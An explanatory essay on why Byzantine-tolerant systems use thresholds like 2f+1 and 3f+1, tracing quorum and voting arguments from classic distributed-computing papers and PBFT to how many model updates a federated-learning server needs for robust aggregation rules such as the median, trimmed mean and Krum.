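# The 2f+1 threshold in Byzantine-tolerant systems, and how many model updates a server needs before it can filter them

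## Faulty participants, model updates and the numbers n, f and m

Byzantine fault tolerance is a distributed system's ability to keep working correctly while some of its participants behave arbitrarily. The participants may be copies of a database, processors in an aircraft, or phones that jointly train a keyboard's word predictor. The system's designer chooses f, the largest number of misbehaving participants the system must withstand. Under a common rule, the system then waits for 2f+1 answers before it acts. The rule comes from distributed computing, where honest participants usually give identical answers. In federated learning, a way of training a machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, the answers are long lists of numbers that differ even when everyone is honest, so waiting for 2f+1 of them may not give the same protection.

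### Byzantine faults and crashes

In the simplest kind of failure, a computer crashes and sends nothing more, but everything it sent before the crash was correct. A Byzantine participant is worse because it may send wrong answers, send different answers to different recipients, fall silent at the most damaging moment, or coordinate these actions with other faulty participants. Every other participant is honest, meaning it follows the protocol.

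The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals who must agree on a common plan although some of them may be traitors. The loyal generals follow the algorithm, while the traitors can do anything they wish.

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) orders faults by how destructive they are. The least destructive is the fail-stop fault, where a processor works correctly until it halts for good. Next are omission faults, where a processor follows its protocol but loses some of the messages it should send or receive. Byzantine faults are the most destructive because the processor can behave arbitrarily, though it does slightly less damage if messages carry signatures that nobody else can forge. Even without signatures, the receiver of a message in the paper's model knows who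 sent it. A Byzantine client can therefore lie about its own update but cannot submit updates under other clients' names. An attacker who registers ten clients counts as ten Byzantine participants.

The definition applies regardless of motive, so it covers both a hospital whose staff mislabelled its scans and a saboteur who invents an update. Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* that Byzantine behaviour can be malicious or can result from a temporary malfunction that corrupted a component's internal state.

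Planning for the worst case takes extra resources, so engineers often assume that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly. Lamport and colleagues accepted this assumption for ordinary purposes but not for systems that need extremely high reliability. In federated learning, the assumption seems weak because the clients are other people's machines, and the server's operator has little control over what runs on them.

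### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The text people type and the photos they take on their phones are excellent training data for language and image models, but also private, so the researchers proposed leaving the data on the phones and doing the training there.

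Training proceeds in rounds. The server chooses some clients and sends them the current model, which is a vector of parameters. Each client trains that model for a while on its own data and sends back an update, the vector of changes that its training produced (in some systems a gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the error). The server combines the updates, applies the result to the model, and starts again. In the plainest version it takes the average:

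$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i$$

Here $w_t$ is the model at the start of round t, $u_i$ is the update from client i, and m is the number of updates the server has collected. McMahan and colleagues weighted each client in proportion to its number of training examples and called the method Federated Averaging.

The number of participants varies enormously between the two settings that *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes. In the cross-silo setting, typically 2 to 100 organisations train a model together, and nearly all of them are available nearly all the time. In the cross-device setting, there are between a million and ten billion phones or similar devices, of which the server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round. It should expect at least 5% of those selected to fail or drop out, for example because a phone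 is unplugged from its charger.

The server cannot check a client's computation by repeating it, because the data never leave the client. If the server had a representative data sample, it could at least test each update on that sample, but Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, observe that such a sample is not always available and may raise the privacy problem again. McMahan and colleagues listed "clients that never respond or send corrupted updates" among the practical issues that a deployed system must handle, but left these issues outside the scope of their paper.

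### Why the average fails

Suppose the model has a single parameter and three clients send the updates 1.0, 1.2 and 1000, of which the first two are honest. The average is about 334, far from both honest updates. The median, which is the middle value when the updates are sorted, is 1.2.

The Byzantine client can do better than cause random damage. If it knows the two honest numbers, it can make the average come out at any value U by sending 3U − 2.2. To get −50, it sends −152.2. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general statement. Take any rule that multiplies each update $V_i$ by a fixed non-zero weight $\lambda_i$ and adds up the results. If client n is Byzantine, it can force the output to be any vector U by sending

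$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i .$$

Substituting this into the weighted sum cancels every honest contribution and leaves U. Giving the client a small weight doesn't prevent this, because the client divides by that weight. Setting the weight to zero would prevent it, but the server would have to know which client to exclude.

Whatever the third client sends in place of 1000, the median of the three numbers stays between 1.0 and 1.2. Blanchard and colleagues state the general rule for single numbers: as long as fewer than half of the values are Byzantine, honest values bound the median from both sides. The third client can still move the median within those bounds. Sending 1.1 makes the median 1.1, and if the honest values had been 1.0 and 7.0, the client could have picked any result between them. The median therefore gives little protection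 when the honest values are far apart.

Robust aggregation means combining updates by a rule, such as a median, that keeps a bounded number of Byzantine updates from moving the result arbitrarily far. Real updates are vectors with many coordinates and no natural order from smallest to largest, so methods for single numbers have to be adapted, and different rules do this differently. Byzantine updates can still affect the result under such a rule. Avent and colleagues describe backdoor attacks, which make a model fail on a few chosen inputs while its overall accuracy stays good. The updates that plant a backdoor can look much like honest ones, and defences against cruder sabotage often miss them.

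Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine participants know the server's aggregation rule and the honest updates, and can plan together. Recent work such as *ProDiGy* (2025) makes the same assumption. Every client receives the model, but an attacker would need unusual access to see all the honest updates before sending its own. Researchers assume such a strong attacker because a guarantee proved against it also holds against weaker ones.

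### Three different counts

Much of the confusion about 2f+1 comes from running together three numbers that answer different questions.

- n is the number of participants in the whole system.
- f is the assumed upper bound on how many of those n are Byzantine.
- m is the number of answers or updates the server collects before it acts.

Another name for m is the quorum size, a quorum being a set of participants large enough for the system to act on their answers. (Quorums have a second use, which depends on how they overlap, but a single server filtering updates does not need it.)

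Papers on robust aggregation often use one letter for both n and m, which is valid in models where the server has a vector for every participant. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, the server acts on n vectors in every round, and if a Byzantine worker sends nothing, the server uses a vector of zeros in its place. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), the server also receives one vector from each of n clients in each round. A requirement that such a paper places on n, such as n > 2f, applies to the number of vectors that go into the aggregation rule, which is m in a system where some clients do not answer.

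The bound f does not shrink when the server collects fewer updates. If ten clients in the system may be Byzantine, then ten of the first twenty updates may be Byzantine too, because a Byzantine client can skip the training and answer quickly.

The designer chooses f before the system runs, and the server does not measure it. Engineers can use failure statistics to estimate f for hardware, but there may be no comparable data for clients that a stranger controls. Chen and colleagues analysed what happens when the chosen bound is wrong. If the true number of Byzantine clients exceeds the bound, the result can be arbitrarily bad, even with a rule that is provably robust up to that bound. A system built for f = 10 may still work with twelve Byzantine clients if their attacks are clumsy, but this is not guaranteed. If the bound is too high, the guarantee holds, but the best worst-case accuracy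 that any rule can guarantee gets worse as the bound rises.

Filtering also does not identify which clients are Byzantine. In the example above, the median excluded 1000, but it also excluded the honest 1.0. A client whose update lies far from the rest may just have unusual data.

### Late answers and differing data

A system is synchronous if there is a known limit on how long an honest participant's message can take, and asynchronous if there is none. Dwork and colleagues also require a synchronous system to have a limit on how much faster one processor may run than another. Lamport and colleagues observed that a receiver can detect a missing message only by a time-out, which is conclusive only if the receiver knows the longest time an honest message could take. A server in a synchronous system can therefore conclude that a client is faulty if it has not answered by the deadline, but in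 an asynchronous system the server cannot tell whether the client will never answer or is about to.

Machine-learning papers use "synchronous" and "asynchronous" more loosely. McMahan and colleagues call their scheme synchronous because it proceeds in rounds, and "asynchronous" often describes a server that applies each update as soon as it arrives. A server can work in rounds over a network with no known delay limit, so it helps to check which sense a paper uses.

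A straggler is an honest client whose update arrives late. Avent and colleagues describe a typical round in which the server may drop stragglers once "a sufficient number of devices have reported results". They give no formula for that number, and without Byzantine clients, choosing it is mostly a matter of efficiency.

A straggler's update is stale if the client computed it on an older version of the model than the one the server holds when the update arrives. Even an honest client's stale update can point in a direction that no longer improves the model.

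Client data are heterogeneous when the clients' datasets differ in distribution, so that honest updates disagree even without any noise. On phones this is the normal case, since one person's messages do not represent everybody's. Chen and colleagues measure the disagreement by how far each honest client's gradient $g_k$ lies from the honest average $\bar g$, and assume a limit $G^2$ on the mean squared distance:

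$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal H}\lVert g_k-\bar g\rVert^2 \le G^2,$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients. Blanchard and colleagues, by contrast, assume that all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution, which leaves only sampling noise between them. The difference bears directly on filtering. The more honest clients disagree, the more room a Byzantine update has to pass for one of theirs.

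Lateness and heterogeneity also interact. McMahan and colleagues give the example that American English speakers' phones are likely to be plugged in at different times from British English speakers' phones. A server that always proceeds with the earliest answers could then repeatedly leave out one dialect, even if no client is Byzantine.

### Forty clients

A group of hospitals that train a diagnostic model together might form a system of n = 40 clients. The designers assume that at most f = 10 of them are Byzantine, so at least 30 are honest, though nobody knows which ones.

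The common rule calls for 2f+1 = 21 updates. The server can be sure of eventually receiving at most n−f = 30, because all ten Byzantine clients may stay silent.

Suppose the server has received 21 updates in a round, of which up to ten may be fabricated. The other 19 clients have not answered, and some of them may be honest hospitals with slow connections and patients unlike those at any other hospital. The server could combine the updates it has, wait for 30, or wait for all 40, which might never arrive. How many updates does it need before it can filter them and proceed?

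## Where 2f+1 comes from: outvoting liars and making quorums overlap

In distributed computing, the number 2f+1 comes from two main arguments. First, if at most f of 2f+1 answers are false, the true answers form a majority. Second, in a system of 3f+1 participants, any two groups of 2f+1 share at least one honest member. Only the majority argument is relevant to a single server that has received updates from 21 of the 40 hospitals.

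The participants in this literature are usually replicas, which are copies of one service running on separate computers. A requester, which most papers call the client, sends a request to the replicas and collects their answers. The replicas therefore correspond to the clients in federated learning.

### Outvoting false answers

Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), a tutorial on keeping a service running by replicating it, gives the plainest version of the voting argument. Each replica runs the same deterministic program from the same starting state and processes the same requests in the same order, so all honest replicas produce the same output. If there are 2f+1 replicas and at most f are Byzantine, at least f+1 outputs are correct and identical, so the requester takes the majority output.

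With f = 1, three replicas of a bank's ledger might report balances of 500, 500 and 9,000. With f = 2 and five replicas, the two Byzantine replicas may agree beforehand to report 9,000, but the three honest replicas still report 500. With only four replicas, the vote could tie.

The requester can stop waiting once f+1 answers match, because at least one of them comes from an honest replica and the value is therefore correct. The f+1 honest replicas will eventually supply that many matches even if the Byzantine ones never answer. The system must have 2f+1 replicas in total. A requester that fixes the number of answers in advance must also collect 2f+1, because up to f of them may be false and it needs f+1 true ones.

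Replicas that can only crash never give a false output, so Schneider requires only f+1 of them. After f crashes, one replica is left, and the requester can believe whatever it reports. The Byzantine case needs f more replicas because the requester can't trust any single answer.

All this depends on honest replicas giving identical answers, and it is easy to build a system in which they don't. Schneider describes a control program that repeatedly reads a sensor and adjusts a valve or motor. Its outputs depend on how fast the loop runs, so two honest replicas could differ. The remedy is to have a separate process read the sensor and send each reading to the replicas as a request. Lamport and colleagues describe two honest processors reading a clock while it is advancing, where one gets the old time and the other gets the new. If a third processor is Byzantine, it can report the same time as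 either one and decide the vote, or report a different time from both and leave no majority.

### Giving every replica the same input

Even deterministic replicas disagree if their inputs differ, and the source of an input may be faulty. A broken sensor can send 1 to one replica and 2 to another. Lamport and colleagues observe that connecting all the replicas to the sensor by the same wire doesn't solve this, because some may interpret a marginal signal as 0 and others as 1. The replicas therefore have to tell one another what they received, and Byzantine replicas can lie at this stage too.

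In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) worked out when such an exchange can succeed. Each of n processors holds a private value. After exchanging messages, all honest processors must have the same list of n values, and the entry for each honest processor must be its true value. The entry for a Byzantine processor can be anything, as long as it is the same in every honest processor's list. In this model, the receiver always knows the sender, and messages arrive almost at once, so lateness plays no part in the result.

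*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* proved that a solution exists if and only if n ≥ 3f+1. Lamport recalls in his note on the paper that people had generally assumed three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them. Three are enough for a vote, but not for agreeing on the input.

To see why, suppose that processor C is Byzantine and tells A that its value is 1 and B that its value is 2. When A and B tell each other what they heard, A has a 1 from C and a report from B that C said 2. A would have received the same messages if C were honest with the value 1 and B were lying, and in that case A would have to record 1. Since A cannot tell the two cases apart, it records 1 in both. By the same reasoning B records 2, so the two honest processors disagree. More rounds of messages don't help, because in every round C can keep acting toward A as if its value were 1 and toward B as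 if it were 2.

For larger systems with n ≤ 3f, Pease and colleagues divide the processors into three groups of at most f members each. One entire group may then be Byzantine, and the groups can take the roles of A, B and C. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport and colleagues reach the same bound by contradiction. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

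A fourth processor, D, removes the ambiguity when f = 1. In the first round every processor sends its value to the others, and in the second round each passes on what it heard. A, B and D then each decide C's value from three reports: what C told A, what C told B and what C told D. They record a value that appears at least twice, or a blank if none does. If C is Byzantine, then A, B and D are all honest and relay its messages faithfully, so they hold the same three reports and record the same result. If C is honest and D lies about what C said, A still has two matching reports, its own and B's, and records C's true value.

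The general method takes f+1 rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly because processors relay what others claim to have heard. The 1982 version takes 9 messages to spread one general's order among four generals when f = 1, and 156 among seven generals when f = 2.

More than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they only have to agree approximately. Lamport and colleagues found this for generals who must attack within ten minutes of one another. Any method for agreeing on a rough time could also settle a choice between attack and retreat, since the commander could name one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat".

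Signatures lower the number. The impossibility proof depends on a Byzantine processor's ability to misreport what another processor said, which unforgeable signatures on every message prevent. Suppose there are three generals, and the commander is a traitor who signs an order to attack for one lieutenant and an order to retreat for the other. The lieutenants forward the signed orders to each other. Both then see that the commander signed contradictory orders and must be the traitor, so they follow the same rule for that case, such as retreating. If the commander is loyal, there is only one signed order, and a lying lieutenant cannot forge another. Pease and colleagues showed that with signatures the honest processors can reach agreement however many of the others are faulty.

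A vote on the replicas' outputs still requires an honest majority. With signatures and a known delay limit, a replicated service therefore needs 2f+1 replicas, the same number given in Lamport's note. Lamport adds that signatures meant only to catch random faults are much easier to implement than true digital signatures. He thinks most people missed this and used 3f+1 processors where 2f+1 would have been enough.

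### Making two quorums overlap

The saving from signatures disappears when the network has no known delay limit. A requester cannot tell silent replicas from slow ones, so it must be prepared to act on n−f answers. Two requests, even from the same requester, may then get answers from different quorums. If these quorums share no honest replica, information stored in one may never reach the other.

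The University of Washington's lecture slides *Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2018) give an example with three replicas, A, B and C, which each store X = 0. B is Byzantine. A requester writes X = 1, and because C is slow, the requester stops waiting once A and B have acknowledged the write. B then discards the new value. When someone later reads X, A is slow, and B and C both answer 0. C is honest but never received the write. The reader therefore misses a completed write, even though only one of the three replicas is faulty.

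To prevent this, the designer needs a quorum size m at which any two quorums share an honest replica. Two quorums of m replicas contain 2m members if shared members count twice, and the system has only n replicas, so

$$|Q_1\cap Q_2|\ \ge\ 2m-n .$$

Up to f of the shared replicas may be Byzantine. At least one is honest if the overlap has f+1 members:

$$2m-n\ \ge\ f+1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ \ge\ \frac{n+f+1}{2}.$$

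The quorum must also be small enough to assemble when all f Byzantine replicas stay silent, so m can be at most n−f. Together the two conditions are

$$\frac{n+f+1}{2}\ \le\ m\ \le\ n-f .$$

A suitable m exists only if the left side is no larger than the right side, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f+1. In the smallest possible system, n = 3f+1, both sides equal 2f+1, so the quorum size must be 2f+1.

With f = 1, there are four replicas and quorums of three. Suppose a write of X = 1 reaches A, B and C, and a later read reaches B, C and D. B is Byzantine and answers 0, and D is honest but missed the write, so it also answers 0. Only C answers 1, so a majority vote would return 0. The requester instead returns 1, because each stored value carries a timestamp and the writer's signature, and the requester takes the properly signed value with the latest timestamp. Although B can hide the new value, it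 cannot forge a newer one.

In *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols* (1985), Bracha and Toueg proved that for asynchronous agreement protocols that finish with probability 1, (2n+1)/3 correct processes, rounded up, are necessary and sufficient when the others may lie. Since n−f processes are correct, this means n ≥ 3f+1. If processes can only crash, at least (n+1)/2, rounded up, must be correct, which means n ≥ 2f+1.

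The number 2f+1 also appears in systems whose replicas may crash but never lie. Paxos, a standard protocol for such systems, runs on 2f+1 replicas with quorums of f+1. Two of these quorums may share just one replica, but one is enough because it reports truthfully what it stored.

### Unsigned data and trusted hardware

In the four-replica read, one report from C was enough because B could not forge a signed value. If the values were unsigned, B could invent one with a later timestamp, and the requester could not tell it from C's true report.

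Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, solved this with larger overlaps, in an arrangement they call masking quorums. The requester ignores every value that fewer than f+1 replicas report, which removes anything the Byzantine replicas could have made up among themselves. For the last written value to pass the same test, at least f+1 honest replicas in the overlap must report it. Since another f members of the overlap may be Byzantine, the overlap needs 2f+1 members:

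$$2m-n\ \ge\ 2f+1\quad\text{and}\quad m\ \le\ n-f\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n\ \ge\ 4f+1 .$$

With f = 1, this takes five replicas and quorums of four. Any two quorums share at least three replicas, of which at least two are honest. The minimum overlap is now 2f+1, and a quorum in the smallest system has 3f+1 members.

Malkhi and Reiter's proof also covers faults that a single number f describes badly. The designer lists the sets of servers that might fail together, such as all the machines under one administrator. Masking quorums exist exactly when no four of these sets cover the whole system. One set may be silent during the write, another may be silent during the read, and a third may lie. The remaining servers must still give the requester an answer that a fourth set could not have invented. Signing the data prevents such inventions, so the condition becomes that no three sets cover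 the system. If the list contains every set of f servers, the two conditions reduce to n > 4f and n > 3f.

A requester can use the test of f+1 matching reports only if it knows f. Otherwise it can take the most frequent reply, but Malkhi and Reiter proved that this works only if n ≥ 5f. Honest replicas that missed the latest write report the old value, and Byzantine replicas can vote for it too. Combining voting with overlapping quorums in this way therefore requires more replicas than either signatures or the f+1 test.

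Choosing the members carefully can make quorums much smaller. If 100 servers are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid and f = 1, a quorum can be defined as one full column plus three full rows, 37 servers in all. The column of one quorum crosses the three rows of any other, so the two share at least three servers, as masking requires. If any set of m servers counted as a quorum, m would have to be at least 52. Malkhi and Reiter proposed the grid to reduce the load on each server, but the requester must hear from a complete column and three complete rows, because an arbitrary set of 37 servers may not share three with every quorum.

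Trusted hardware lowers the number of replicas by restricting what a Byzantine replica can do. Suppose each replica contains a tamper-proof component that numbers and signs every outgoing message and never uses the same number twice. The replica can no longer send conflicting messages under one number to different recipients. If recipients also reject any gap in the numbering, it cannot conceal a message that it sent earlier. A replica that belongs to both quorums then carries information between them even if it is Byzantine, so the overlap needs only one member:

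$$2m-n\ \ge\ 1\quad\text{and}\quad m\ \le\ n-f\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n\ \ge\ 2f+1 .$$

In the smallest system the quorums have f+1 members, as in Paxos. The saving depends on no fault or attack reaching the component. An attacker who extracts its signing key can send conflicting messages again, and the single replica that two quorums share may be the compromised one.

### What 2f+1 and f+1 do in PBFT

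The best-known protocol that uses quorums of 2f+1 is PBFT, which *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) introduced for networks such as the internet. The closest earlier systems relied on time limits for correctness, so an attacker could delay honest replicas until the others took them for faulty and excluded them. Delaying a replica is generally easier than breaking into one. Late messages never make PBFT return a wrong result, although it may stop making progress while delays keep growing. A file system that Castro and Liskov built on PBFT was only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one.

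PBFT has n = 3f+1 replicas. One of them, the primary, proposes the order in which all replicas execute requests, and the others are backups. A request goes through four steps.

1. The primary gives the request a sequence number and announces it to the backups.
2. Each backup that accepts the number sends a "prepare" message to all other replicas. A replica that holds the primary's announcement and 2f matching "prepare" messages has a prepared certificate, which represents 2f+1 replicas.
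3. A replica with a prepared certificate sends a "commit" message to all the others. Once it has 2f+1 matching "commit" messages, counting its own, it executes the request as soon as it has executed all earlier ones.
4. Each replica sends its result to the requester, which accepts a result when f+1 replicas have reported it.

The prepared certificate prevents a faulty primary from giving one sequence number to two requests. If two requests had certificates for number 7 under the same primary, their quorums would share an honest replica. That replica would have accepted both requests, but an honest replica accepts only one.

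The commit step is there in case the primary is replaced. Suppose a replica executed request 7 as soon as it had a prepared certificate, and the primary then failed. The new primary might not know about the certificate and could assign number 7 to a different request. Once a replica has 2f+1 "commit" messages, it knows that a quorum has claimed to hold prepared certificates. Every quorum of 2f+1 then includes at least one honest replica that does hold one, as Michael explains in the lecture slides *Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. The new primary must collect reports from a quorum before it starts, so it learns which request has number 7.

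The requester needs only f+1 matching replies because the replicas have already settled the order. All honest replicas compute the same result, and at least one of any f+1 replies comes from an honest replica. This step is Schneider's vote. Similarly, backups join a request to replace the primary once f+1 replicas have made it, since at least one of those must be honest.

Replicas also use both numbers when they delete old records. In Castro and Liskov's longer account, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), a replica clears its log only after 2f+1 replicas have confirmed the same saved state. At least f+1 of them are honest, so a replica that falls behind can still find f+1 matching confirmations later, even if every Byzantine replica withdraws its own.

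Castro and Liskov justified the total of 3f+1 differently in the two papers. In 1999 they argued that a system can count on hearing from only n−f replicas. The f missing ones may be honest but slow, so f of those that answered may be Byzantine. The honest answers, which may number only n−2f, must outnumber the false ones, so n−2f > f. In 2002 they considered a write and a later read that each reach n−f replicas. The two sets may share only n−2f replicas, and f of those may be Byzantine. At least one shared replica must be honest, so n−3f must be at least one. Both arguments lead to n > 3f, so people can easily quote the result without noticing whether it rests on outvoting or on overlap.

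PBFT's replicas vote twice, in steps 2 and 3, and several recent blockchain protocols save one of these rounds by tolerating a smaller share of Byzantine participants. *Minimmit* (Chou, Lewis-Pye and O'Grady, 2025) finalises a leader's proposal after a single round of voting if n ≥ 5f+1. zkSecurity's *Optimistic One-Vote-Round Finality in BFT Consensus* explains why this works, and the reason is again an overlap. A participant finalises a proposal after n−f votes, and the next leader hears from n−f participants before proposing. At least n−3f honest participants belong to both groups. If n > 5f, they make up more than half of those the new leader hears from, so the leader can see that it must build on the earlier proposal. With f = 1 there are six participants and groups of five, and at least three of the five that the leader hears from are honest voters for the earlier proposal. The protocol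 is faster than PBFT but tolerates just under 20% Byzantine participants instead of just under 33%.

### Quorum sizes when n is larger than 3f+1

Because so many protocols set n = 3f+1, people often remember 2f+1 as the size of a Byzantine quorum in general. It is too small as soon as the system has even one more replica. With f = 1 and five replicas, the quorums {A, B, C} and {C, D, E} have three members each and share only C, which may be Byzantine. The smallest quorum size that guarantees an honest replica in every overlap is

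$$m=\left\lceil\frac{n+f+1}{2}\right\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The formula is as old as the subject. Pease and colleagues' 1980 algorithm looks for sets of more than (n+f)/2 processors that support the same value, and the proof uses the fact that any two such sets share more than f members.

For the 40 hospitals with f = 10, the formula gives 26. Suppose they had no central server and voted among themselves on which version of the diagnostic model was current. If 21 votes were enough, one group of 21 could confirm model P while another confirmed model Q. The groups might share only 2·21 − 40 = 2 members, and two Byzantine hospitals could split the system by voting for both models. Groups of 25 might share just ten members, all of them Byzantine. Groups of 26 share at least twelve, so at least two are honest and would not have voted for both models. Any quorum size from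 26 to 30 would work. A quorum of 21 would be right for 31 hospitals.

The required overlap also depends on what a Byzantine hospital can forge, which changes the result considerably for the same 40 participants:

| What every overlap must contain | Members in the overlap | Smallest n | Quorum size, rounded up | For n = 40 and f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any participant (crashes only, or trusted hardware) | 1 | 2f+1 | (n+1)/2 | 21 |
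| One honest participant (signed data) | f+1 | 3f+1 | (n+f+1)/2 | 26 |
| f+1 honest participants (unsigned data) | 2f+1 | 4f+1 | (n+2f+1)/2 | 31, but only 30 are sure to answer |

The 21 in the table is a bare majority of 40, and it equals 2f+1 only by coincidence in this example. To handle unsigned data, the hospitals would have to admit a 41st member. They would then need quorums of 31, which the 31 honest hospitals could form on their own.

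A single honest server that keeps the only copy of the model has no second quorum to stay consistent with, so it does not need 26 updates to ensure overlap. Several servers that each hold a copy may need that many. The single server is more like Schneider's requester. At least 11 of 21 updates are honest, just as at least 11 of 21 replicas would report the true balance of an account. The requester can recognise the true balance because those 11 reports match, but the server cannot recognise the honest updates this way because they will all differ.

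## Why filtering updates needs more than 2f of them

Only the voting argument applies to a single trusted server, and in a weaker form, because honest updates do not match. Engineers could try to make them match by giving 2f+1 workers the same batch of data and taking the majority result. Blanchard and colleagues rejected this kind of replication because every worker would repeat the same heavy computation, so there would be no benefit to having many workers. Hospitals would also have to show each other their patients' scans. Workers could instead vote on which of their different updates to adopt, but they couldn't check that a proposed update came from real data.

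The server can therefore judge updates only by how they lie relative to one another.

### Why 2f updates are too few

Suppose f = 10, the hospitals' model has a single parameter, and the server acts on 20 updates. Ten hospitals send 0 and ten send 1. Either the hospitals that sent 0 are honest and those that sent 1 are Byzantine, or the reverse. The server receives the same 20 numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same output in both. An output of 0 is wrong if the honest hospitals sent 1, and an output of 1 is wrong if they sent 0. An output of 0.5 is wrong in both cases, even though the honest hospitals all agree.

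To turn this into a proof, we need to say what counts as wrong. Resistance to attack is not enough by itself. As Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, no Byzantine client can influence a server that always outputs zero, but such a server learns nothing. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, require the output F to stay close to the average of the honest updates. Since the server doesn't know which updates are honest, the requirement covers every set S of m−f updates that might be the honest ones:

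$$\lVert F-\bar x_S\rVert^2\ \le\ \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\bar x_S$ is the average of the updates in S, and κ is the robustness coefficient, a fixed number that depends on the rule. The output may differ from this average only in proportion to how much the honest updates disagree. If S consists of the ten zeros, the right-hand side is zero, so F must be exactly 0. If S consists of the ten ones, F must be exactly 1 for the same reason. F cannot equal both, so no value of κ works. The same problem arises with fewer than 2f updates, because the server can still split them into two groups of at most f, either of which may be Byzantine.

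Randomness doesn't help either. A server that flips a coin to choose between the two groups is right only half the time. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) extends the proof to rules that may sometimes fail. Half the users report −1 and half report +1, and the output must land within 1/2 of the honest value with probability at least 2/3. A rule that achieved this whichever half was honest would have to land near both −1 and +1 at once at least a third of the time, which is impossible.

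Training for many rounds does not, in general, let the server find out who is lying. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) shows this by proving the same limit for the final result of the optimisation. Byzantine hospitals can behave in every round like honest hospitals with different patients.

The limit assumes that the server has only the updates and must produce one answer. Yin and colleagues mention research that relaxes one of these conditions to learn from data that are mostly adversarial. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns several candidate answers, at least one of which is approximately right. In semi-verified learning, the algorithm has a small amount of trusted data in addition to the untrusted data. A server with a few hundred verified scans could use them to test both candidate models from the example, but many federated systems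 have no such data.

### Why 2f+1 are enough for single numbers

A 21st update breaks the tie. The server sorts the 21 numbers and takes the eleventh, the median. The first eleven numbers, including the median, are no larger than the median. At most ten of them are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. Likewise, at least one of the last eleven, which are no smaller than the median, is honest. The median therefore lies between two honest values, or equals one, whatever the Byzantine hospitals send.

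The argument works for any f and any m ≥ 2f+1, because each half of the sorted list then has at least f+1 members. A Byzantine participant can still move the median within the honest range, as in the earlier example with three clients.

The trimmed mean uses more of the data. The server removes the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the remaining m−2f, so it needs m > 2f for at least one value to remain. If a Byzantine value survives the trimming, at most f−1 of the f values removed at each end were Byzantine, so at least one honest value was above the survivor and at least one was below it. With 30 updates and f = 10, the server averages the middle ten. With 21 updates and the same f, only the median is left.

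### Medians of vectors

A real update has thousands or billions of coordinates. The simplest extension is to take the median or trimmed mean of each coordinate separately. Yin and colleagues analysed both methods. The minimum is still 2f+1, because the argument for single numbers applies to every coordinate. But the result can be a vector that no honest client would have proposed.

Suppose f = 1 and the server receives three updates. Two honest clients send (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a Byzantine client sends (0, 0, 1). Two of the three values in each coordinate are 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). Each coordinate of the median is within the range of the honest values, but the model doesn't move, although either honest update alone would have moved it by a distance of 1.

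Small errors in many coordinates can also add up to a large one. Allouah and colleagues prove that the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean meet their requirement whenever m > 2f, but the variance in that requirement is a sum over all coordinates. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the error with the spread of honest updates in any one direction. If the server knows only a limit on that spread, the error of both methods can be √d times that of the best possible rules, where d is the number of coordinates, or 1,000 times for a model with a million parameters.

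The geometric median treats each update as a whole and is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Suppose the honest updates lie close together and the server considers a point far from them, towards the Byzantine ones. Moving the point one step further away adds about one step to its distance from each of the m−f honest updates. It takes at most one step off its distance from each of the f Byzantine updates, however far away they are. The total distance therefore grows whenever m−f > f, which again means m > 2f.

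This fails if the server squares the distances. Blanchard and colleagues examined a rule that selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. It withstands one Byzantine client but not two. Suppose three honest clients send 0, 1 and 2, and two Byzantine clients send 997 and 250. The 997 raises the average of all five numbers to 250, which is the number the other Byzantine client sent. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server selects 250.

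The server could instead examine every group of m−f updates and choose the one whose members lie closest together. This needs only 2f+1 updates, but the number of groups grows very fast, from 352,716 groups of eleven among 21 updates to about 269 billion groups of 21 among 41.

### Krum and its two extra updates

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed as a cheaper method, gives each update a score based only on its nearest neighbours. For update $V_i$, the server finds the m−f−2 other updates closest to it, a set written N(i), and adds up the squared distances:

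$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2 .$$

It then applies the update with the lowest score. The minimum number of updates follows from the size of N(i).

1. Apart from any given honest update, m−1 others arrived. Its score covers m−f−2 of them and leaves out f+1.
2. At least one of those f+1 is honest. Every neighbour, including any Byzantine one, is therefore no farther away than some honest update, so distances between honest updates limit the honest scores.
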